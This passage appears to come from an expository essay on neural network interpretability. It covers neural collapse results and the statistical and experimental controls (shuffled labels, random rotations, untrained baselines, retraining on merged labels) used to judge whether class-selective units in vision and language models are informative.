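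*Neural Collapse is Globally Optimal in Deep Regularized ResNets and Transformers* (Súkeník, Lampert and Mondelli, 2025) helps explain why depth matters. It proves that with a penalty on the weights, the best solutions for very deep ResNets and transformers are nearly collapsed in the last hidden layer. The distance from exact collapse shrinks roughly with the square root of the number of blocks.

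Their argument relies on residual connections, which let each block make a small change to its input. Suppose the network has to multiply a number by $e^a$. It can do this with $L$ blocks that each multiply by about $1 + a/L$. The total penalty on those weights is

$$L\left(\frac{a}{L}\right)^2 = \frac{a^2}{L}$$

which approaches zero as the network gets deeper. With enough blocks, moving the activities wherever the last layer needs them costs almost nothing, so the unconstrained features model becomes a good description of that layer. (For blocks with two linear layers, the proof also needs the penalty on the earlier weights to weaken with depth.) In experiments with 2 to 34 blocks, the last hidden layer of deeper networks was indeed closer to collapse.

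The proof constrains the earlier layers very little. It constructs a network in which each group of blocks moves a single training example to its final position and leaves all the others where they are. Halfway through such a network, half of the examples haven't moved. Súkeník and colleagues don't expect trained networks to work like this, since processing all the examples together should lower the loss further. They can extend the theorem to any fixed number of final layers, but whether collapse covers a fixed fraction of a deep network remains open. The theorem requires only that the training pictures be distinct and the classes be the same size, so it would also hold for random labels.

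Gawade, Fischer and colleagues (2026), in *A Closed Form Depth-Width Law for Neural Collapse in Deep Linear Networks*, derived how the change builds up across layers in networks without nonlinear functions, assuming very symmetrical data. Each layer then reduces the ratio of variation within classes to variation between them by the same factor. If each layer left 80% of the ratio, about half of the original would remain after three layers and 11% after ten. In wide networks, the total reduction depends on depth divided by width, so doubling both leaves it about the same. In trained linear networks, the ratio fell more slowly in the first layers and then followed the predicted factor.

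### Collapsed layers without class-specific units

These results support the claim that activity becomes grouped by class well before the output, at least in the layers and networks researchers have measured. But the measures of collapse can't detect whether single units in those layers are class-specific.

Gawade and colleagues explain that, once the labels are fixed, class shrinkage, the angles between class means and the alignment with a suitable readout depend only on the dot products between the activities of pairs of training pictures. Rotations leave these dot products unchanged, so a layer of class-specific units scores the same on all three measures as a rotated version with no such units.

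The three-bit network illustrates this without any rotation. All pictures of a class produce the same pattern, so there is no variation within classes, and choosing the class with the nearest mean always gives the right answer. The network falls short of full collapse only because some pairs of patterns differ in one place and others in two or three.

Adding four units fixes that. Three of them cover the three pairs of original units, and each is on when exactly one unit in its pair is on. The fourth is on when an odd number of the original three are on. Any two classes now differ in exactly four of the seven units. After subtracting the average activity, the cosine between any two class means is −1/7, the value for a perfect simplex frame with eight classes. Aligning the readout with those means completes the collapse. Yet each new unit, like the original three, is on for four classes and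 has an index of 0.4.

A theoretical result also suggests that classes share units in intermediate layers. Súkeník, Lampert and Mondelli (2024), in *Neural Collapse versus Low-rank Bias*, studied an unconstrained features model with several nonlinear layers after the freely optimized activations, but without residual connections. With more than two layers and more than two classes, full collapse in every layer is generally not the best solution. Weight penalties on many layers favour lower-rank solutions, in which the class means span fewer independent directions than they would under full collapse.

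When the class means have low rank, few classes can have a unit to themselves. Suppose one unit is active for frogs and for no other class. Every other class mean is zero at that unit, so no linear combination of them can reproduce the frog mean, and the frog mean adds one to the rank. The number of classes with an exclusive unit therefore can't exceed the rank. If ten classes have means of rank six, at least four classes have to rely entirely on shared units.

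But training doesn't always find the best solution. Garrod and Keating (2024), in *The Persistence of Neural Collapse Despite Low-Rank Bias*, extended the low-rank result to cross-entropy, but also found that collapsed solutions are more common in the loss surface than the alternatives. They think this is why researchers observe deep collapse so often. To know whether an intermediate layer of a particular network has high or low rank, or how selective its units are, researchers therefore need to measure that layer.

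## How can one tell whether a selective unit is informative?

A selective unit is informative if its preference shows something about the network that we couldn't have predicted from the labels and the test pictures. We first have to rule out other explanations for the preference: chance, the labels, an arbitrary choice of coordinates, and patterns in the pictures that even an untrained network would pick up. Each explanation needs its own control, and an output unit that merely follows its label can pass most of these controls.

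### Chance

The class selectivity index is based on whichever class has the highest mean activity. Even when a unit's activity is purely random, some class will have the highest mean by chance, so the unit scores above zero.

Suppose a unit's activity on every picture is a random number from an exponential distribution with a mean of 1. The test set has 1,000 classes with 50 pictures each. An average of 50 such numbers has a standard deviation of 1/√50, or about 0.14. The highest of 1,000 averages is typically about 3.7 standard deviations above the mean, at 1.52, while the other classes average almost exactly 1. The index is then

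$$\frac{1.52 - 1}{1.52 + 1} \approx 0.21$$

This baseline depends on the test set and on the unit, as the same calculation shows for other random units:

| Random unit | Typical index |
|---|---|
| 1,000 classes, 50 pictures each | 0.21 |
| 1,000 classes, 1,300 pictures each | 0.04 |
| 10 classes, 50 pictures each | 0.12 |
| 1,000 classes, 50 pictures each, unit silent on a random 90% of pictures | 0.59 |

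The last row matters most in practice because many hidden units are inactive on most pictures. When the test classes are small, such a unit can score almost 0.6 even if its activity is unrelated to the classes.

Randomly shuffling the class labels among the pictures gives the right baseline for each unit. One keeps the recorded activities fixed and recalculates the index after each shuffle, perhaps 1,000 times. Shuffling removes any link between activity and class but preserves the size of each class and how often the unit is silent. If the real index is higher than 99% of the shuffled ones, chance is an unlikely explanation for that unit. But in a layer of 4,096 units, about 41 would pass this test by chance, so anyone reporting the most selective unit in a layer should compare its index with the highest index in the layer for each shuffle.

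Another option is to choose the unit's preferred class on half of the pictures and calculate the index for that class on the other half. A random unit then scores about zero on average.

Both tests change only the analysis and don't require training a new network, as a random-label control does. They are also easy to pass. A unit that responds to blue will pass because it prefers sharks to foxes, and so will an output unit of any reasonable classifier.

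### The labels

An output unit's selectivity should be compared with the selectivity that the network's accuracy already implies. A typical copy of AlexNet classifies 57.4% of test pictures correctly. If school buses are a typical class and the errors are spread evenly, a unit that is 1 whenever the network answers "school bus" and 0 otherwise would be on for 57.4% of school buses and 0.043% of other pictures. Its selectivity index would be about 0.999. Finding an index of 0.99 in a real output unit therefore adds no information beyond the accuracy.

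A network's accuracy implies much less about the selectivity of its hidden units, since Leavitt and Morcos greatly reduced that selectivity without making the network less accurate. A hidden unit's selectivity could therefore be informative, but the labels may still have caused it.

One test is to train the same architecture on the same pictures with some classes merged under one label. Just reordering the labels isn't enough, because it gives each output unit a new class but leaves the hidden layers with the same task. Yang and colleagues gave airplanes and dogs the same label. A hidden unit in that network that responded to airplanes but not to dogs would be informative, because the labels didn't require the network to tell the two apart. However, Yang and colleagues studied clusters of activity, not single units.

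The closest experiments on units changed the training pictures as well as the labels. In *Object Detectors Emerge in Deep Scene CNNs*, Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2014) compared two networks with AlexNet's architecture, one trained on ImageNet's 1,000 classes and the other on 205 kinds of scene from the Places collection. They passed about 200,000 pictures through both networks, roughly half of objects and half of scenes, and found the 100 that activated each layer most.

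After the second convolutional layer, 55% of these pictures came from ImageNet in the object network and 47% in the scene network. In fc7, the figures were 78% and 24%. The training task had therefore affected the late layer far more than the early one. Single units in the last convolutional layer also differed by task. According to *Places* (2016), the object network had more units for the heads of dogs and people, and the scene network had more for beds, chairs and buildings.

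Zhou, Bau and colleagues (2017), in *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection*, took AlexNets trained on ImageNet or Places and continued training each on the other dataset. They used Network Dissection to label each of the 256 channels in conv5 with its best-matching concept. When training moved from ImageNet to Places, 139 channels kept their concept, and 135 did in the opposite direction. One channel changed from white dogs to waterfalls, and two others changed from dogs to horses and cows, which are common in scenes such as pastures.

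These results show that many preferences in conv5 depend on the training task. They are weaker evidence that the other half do not depend on it, since a channel might keep its concept only because it was already there and remained useful. Training a new network from random weights would be a stricter test. That test would also need two networks trained on identical labels, to measure how many units match when only the random starting weights differ.

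### Random directions

A unit is one direction in a layer's activity, and we can measure the response along any other direction by taking a weighted sum of the units. If most random directions are as selective as the units, the selectivity is a property of the whole layer, and the unit is just one arbitrary direction along which to measure it.

In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) compared individual units with random directions in the same layer. For each unit or direction, they found the unseen pictures that activated it most strongly. In a network for handwritten digits, one unit's top pictures shared a diagonal stroke, while those for one random direction shared a loop at the lower left. The top pictures seemed just as meaningful for random directions as for units, both in this network and in AlexNet. Szegedy and colleagues concluded that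 the meaning lies in the whole space of activity rather than in individual units.

In *Network Dissection*, Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017) tested the claim quantitatively on conv5 of an AlexNet trained on Places. They used pictures in which people had marked 1,197 concepts, including objects, parts, materials and colours. They counted how many concepts had a detector among the layer's 256 channels, using the usual 4% overlap threshold, then applied a random rotation to all the channels and repeated the count.

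The fully rotated layer had detectors for 80% fewer different concepts, and the number fell further as the rotation increased. In the follow-up study, Zhou and colleagues repeated the full rotation ten times on networks trained on Places and on ImageNet, and the number dropped in both.

The rotation removes no information, because the next layer can reverse it. To test whether a network could learn from rotated activity, the follow-up study froze a trained AlexNet up to its last convolutional layer and retrained the layers after it from scratch. Accuracy was 51.9% with the original activity and 51.7% with the rotated activity. So classifying well doesn't require concepts to line up with single units, but in these networks they often do.

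The two studies reached different conclusions mainly because they measured different things. Szegedy and colleagues judged a small number of top pictures by eye, which reveals little about how a direction responds to other pictures. In the follow-up study, for example, one random combination of channels had top pictures that consistently showed heads, but across the whole collection it overlapped with heads less than the best single channel did. The rotation test is more convincing, at least for conv5, but it doesn't settle the question for fully connected layers because Network Dissection needs a response at each position in the picture.

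This control needs as many random directions as there are units, so that the best unit is compared with the best of an equal number of directions. Random directions also produce negative values, so selectivity can be measured with precision or recall but not with the class selectivity index. A clear advantage for the units over the random directions is evidence that their selectivity is informative.

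A unit's advantage in selectivity over rotated units still doesn't show where its preference came from. Output units easily pass this test because rotating a classifier's output layer would mix up the classes and make its units far less selective.

Single units are not necessarily the best things to study, even if they do better than random directions. *The Knowledge Microscope* (2025) compared single neurons in language models with directions learned from the models' activity. The learned directions scored about 0.6 for interpretability, roughly four times as high as the neurons.

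### Objects that no label names

A dog unit in a network trained to name dog breeds may only reflect the training labels. A bed unit in a network trained to name rooms is more informative, because the network has no output unit for beds and its training pictures aren't labelled by whether they contain one. Detecting beds must have helped the network recognise rooms, so we can learn something from the unit about how it does this.

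Zhou, Khosla and colleagues found many such units when they asked people what the 60 pictures that activated each unit most in the last convolutional layer had in common. The scene network had more object detectors than the network trained on objects, even though none of its labels named an object. Fifteen of its 256 units responded to buildings, nine to people and six to lamps, with different units preferring different types of lamp. But 115 units didn't detect objects.

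The scene labels still influenced which objects the units detected. Zhou and colleagues counted how often each object was the best clue for recognising a kind of scene. The number of units detecting an object had a correlation of 0.84 with this count, but only 0.54 with how common the object was in the pictures. A bed unit is therefore not independent of the label "bedroom". It is still informative because the network could have learned the label in other ways, such as from textures or the layout of the room.

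Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network*, studied a VGG-16 trained on 365 kinds of scene. The 512 units in its last convolutional layer matched 51 kinds of object, 22 parts, 12 materials and 8 colours. Unit 150 matched airplanes, with an overlap of 9%. They tested this unit on ImageNet images, which the network had not been trained on, by checking whether the unit's highest activity in a picture exceeded a fixed threshold. The test distinguished airliners and warplanes from other objects with a balanced accuracy of 85.6%, the average of the accuracies on airplanes and on everything else.

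They also found that units important for several scene classes tended to match concepts better than units important for only one class or none. By this measure, the most interpretable units in the layer tended to be shared across classes rather than copies of a single output unit.

The main objection is that these "object detectors" detect objects badly. Gale and colleagues found that every hidden unit they tested, including bus units in networks trained on scenes, had a poor hit rate or many false alarms. The airplane unit has the same problem, since its balanced accuracy corresponds to an informedness of 0.71, lower than the 0.82 of AlexNet's Monarch butterfly unit. Suppose it correctly classifies 85.6% of airplanes and 85.6% of other pictures. ImageNet has 49,900 other pictures for every 100 airplanes, so the unit's activation would exceed its threshold for about 86 airplanes and 7,200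 other pictures.

Gale and colleagues think that whether to call a unit a detector is partly a matter of terminology. They suggest the name might be reasonable if some threshold gives more hits than misses and more hits than false alarms. At the threshold above, the airplane unit gives far more false alarms than hits.

This is a good reason not to call it an airplane detector, but the unit can still be informative. How accurately a unit picks out airplanes is a separate question from why it prefers them. A mediocre airplane unit in a scene classifier can show that the network uses airplanes to recognise airports, even though we can learn nothing new from a very accurate output unit. Experiments that remove units support this kind of interpretation. The four units whose removal most impaired recognition of the class "ski resort" responded to snow, mountains, houses and trees.

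### Untrained and self-supervised networks

Even random weights can produce selective units, because pictures of different classes differ in simple ways such as colour and brightness. To measure this effect, one can give the same network random weights and calculate its units' selectivity scores on the same pictures. A trained unit is informative only to the extent that it scores higher than units in the random network.

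The most thorough recent test of this kind used language models. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) took models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters, made versions with random weights, and trained sparse autoencoders on each version. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that represents a layer's activity using a large set of new units, few of which are active at once. Another language model described what each new unit responded to, and Heap, Lawson and colleagues scored the description by how well it predicted the unit's activity.

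In many settings, the scores were similar for trained and random models, especially larger ones. The scores fell to about chance level when the researchers fed a trained model random noise in place of words, so the similarity wasn't due to a scoring method that would accept anything.

Units in the random models tended to respond to one token or a few, a pattern that is easy to describe, while units in the later layers of the trained models responded to a wider range of tokens. A random network can pass on a word's identity without having learned anything about it, so a high score for a simple preference is weak evidence of learning. Heap and colleagues recommend using random models as a routine baseline.

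Their results concern the units of an autoencoder, so they don't show that random image classifiers contain object detectors. In the random VGG-16 that Muratore and colleagues tested, category information did not rise towards the output, which suggests that the baseline for objects is low.

Self-supervised networks provide a different comparison because they learn from pictures without class labels. Zhou and colleagues examined 12 of them, trained on tasks such as solving jigsaw puzzles made from photographs or predicting the sounds that go with a video frame. These networks had many units for textures but few for objects, so labels seemed to help object units develop. A network trained to add colour to grey pictures had almost no colour units, presumably because its input contained no colour.

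That conclusion now looks too strong. Those networks were trained on early tasks, and nearly all used AlexNet's architecture. Dorszewski and colleagues found object units in newer vision transformers, most of which were trained without class labels.

Some of these newer models learn from captions, which are a weaker form of label. CLIP, which is trained to match pictures with captions, has a well-known unit that responds to Spider-Man in several forms. Researchers have compared it to a human neuron that responded to photographs, drawings and the written name of the actress Halle Berry. In *Neuron Interpretation* (Feucht and Bau, 2024), Feucht finds the comparison odd, partly because CLIP has to connect pictures with high-level concepts to succeed at its task. Captions that name Spider-Man could have taught CLIP that these pictures belong together, even though no one gave it an output unit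 for him. A self-supervised network is therefore a good control only if its training data doesn't supply the concept in another form.

### Two units compared

Output unit 322 of AlexNet, which has an index of 0.991 and a precision of 1.00, is far more accurate than the airplane unit in VGG-16.

| Control | AlexNet output unit 322 | VGG-16 airplane unit |
|---|---|---|
| Shuffled test labels | passes | passes |
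| Random directions | passes | probably passes |
| Untrained network | passes | probably passes |
| Selectivity implied by accuracy | fails | passes |
| Retraining on different labels | fails | not yet clear |

The output unit passes the first three controls because training gave it a strong preference that is specific to the unit. But its scores follow from the network's accuracy and don't show how AlexNet recognises anything. Gale and colleagues used only correctly classified pictures, so this unit's softmax output was below one half on any picture of another class. If at least 100 pictures of its own class had an output above one half, the top 100 had to come from that class, and the precision had to be 1.00. If the network were retrained with another class in place 322, the unit would prefer that class instead.

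The ImageNet result makes it very unlikely that the airplane unit matches its concept by chance, because Bau and colleagues had chosen the concept using other pictures. The unit probably also has an advantage over random directions in VGG-16, but the rotation tests were on AlexNet. The untrained baseline could be well above 50%, since airplanes often appear against a blue sky and a random unit might respond to blue. But the unit's overlap with the airplanes themselves suggests that it responds to more than the sky.

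The labels are the main remaining concern. The network had no airplane class, but it did have classes for airfields, airport terminals, hangars, landing decks and runways. To test the influence of these labels, one could keep all the pictures and merge each class with a similar scene that rarely contains airplanes, such as runways with highways. If a network trained on the merged labels still developed an airplane unit, the unit would not depend on those distinctions. If no such unit appeared, the original unit would still be informative, because it would show that the network had learned to use airplanes to tell a runway from a highway.
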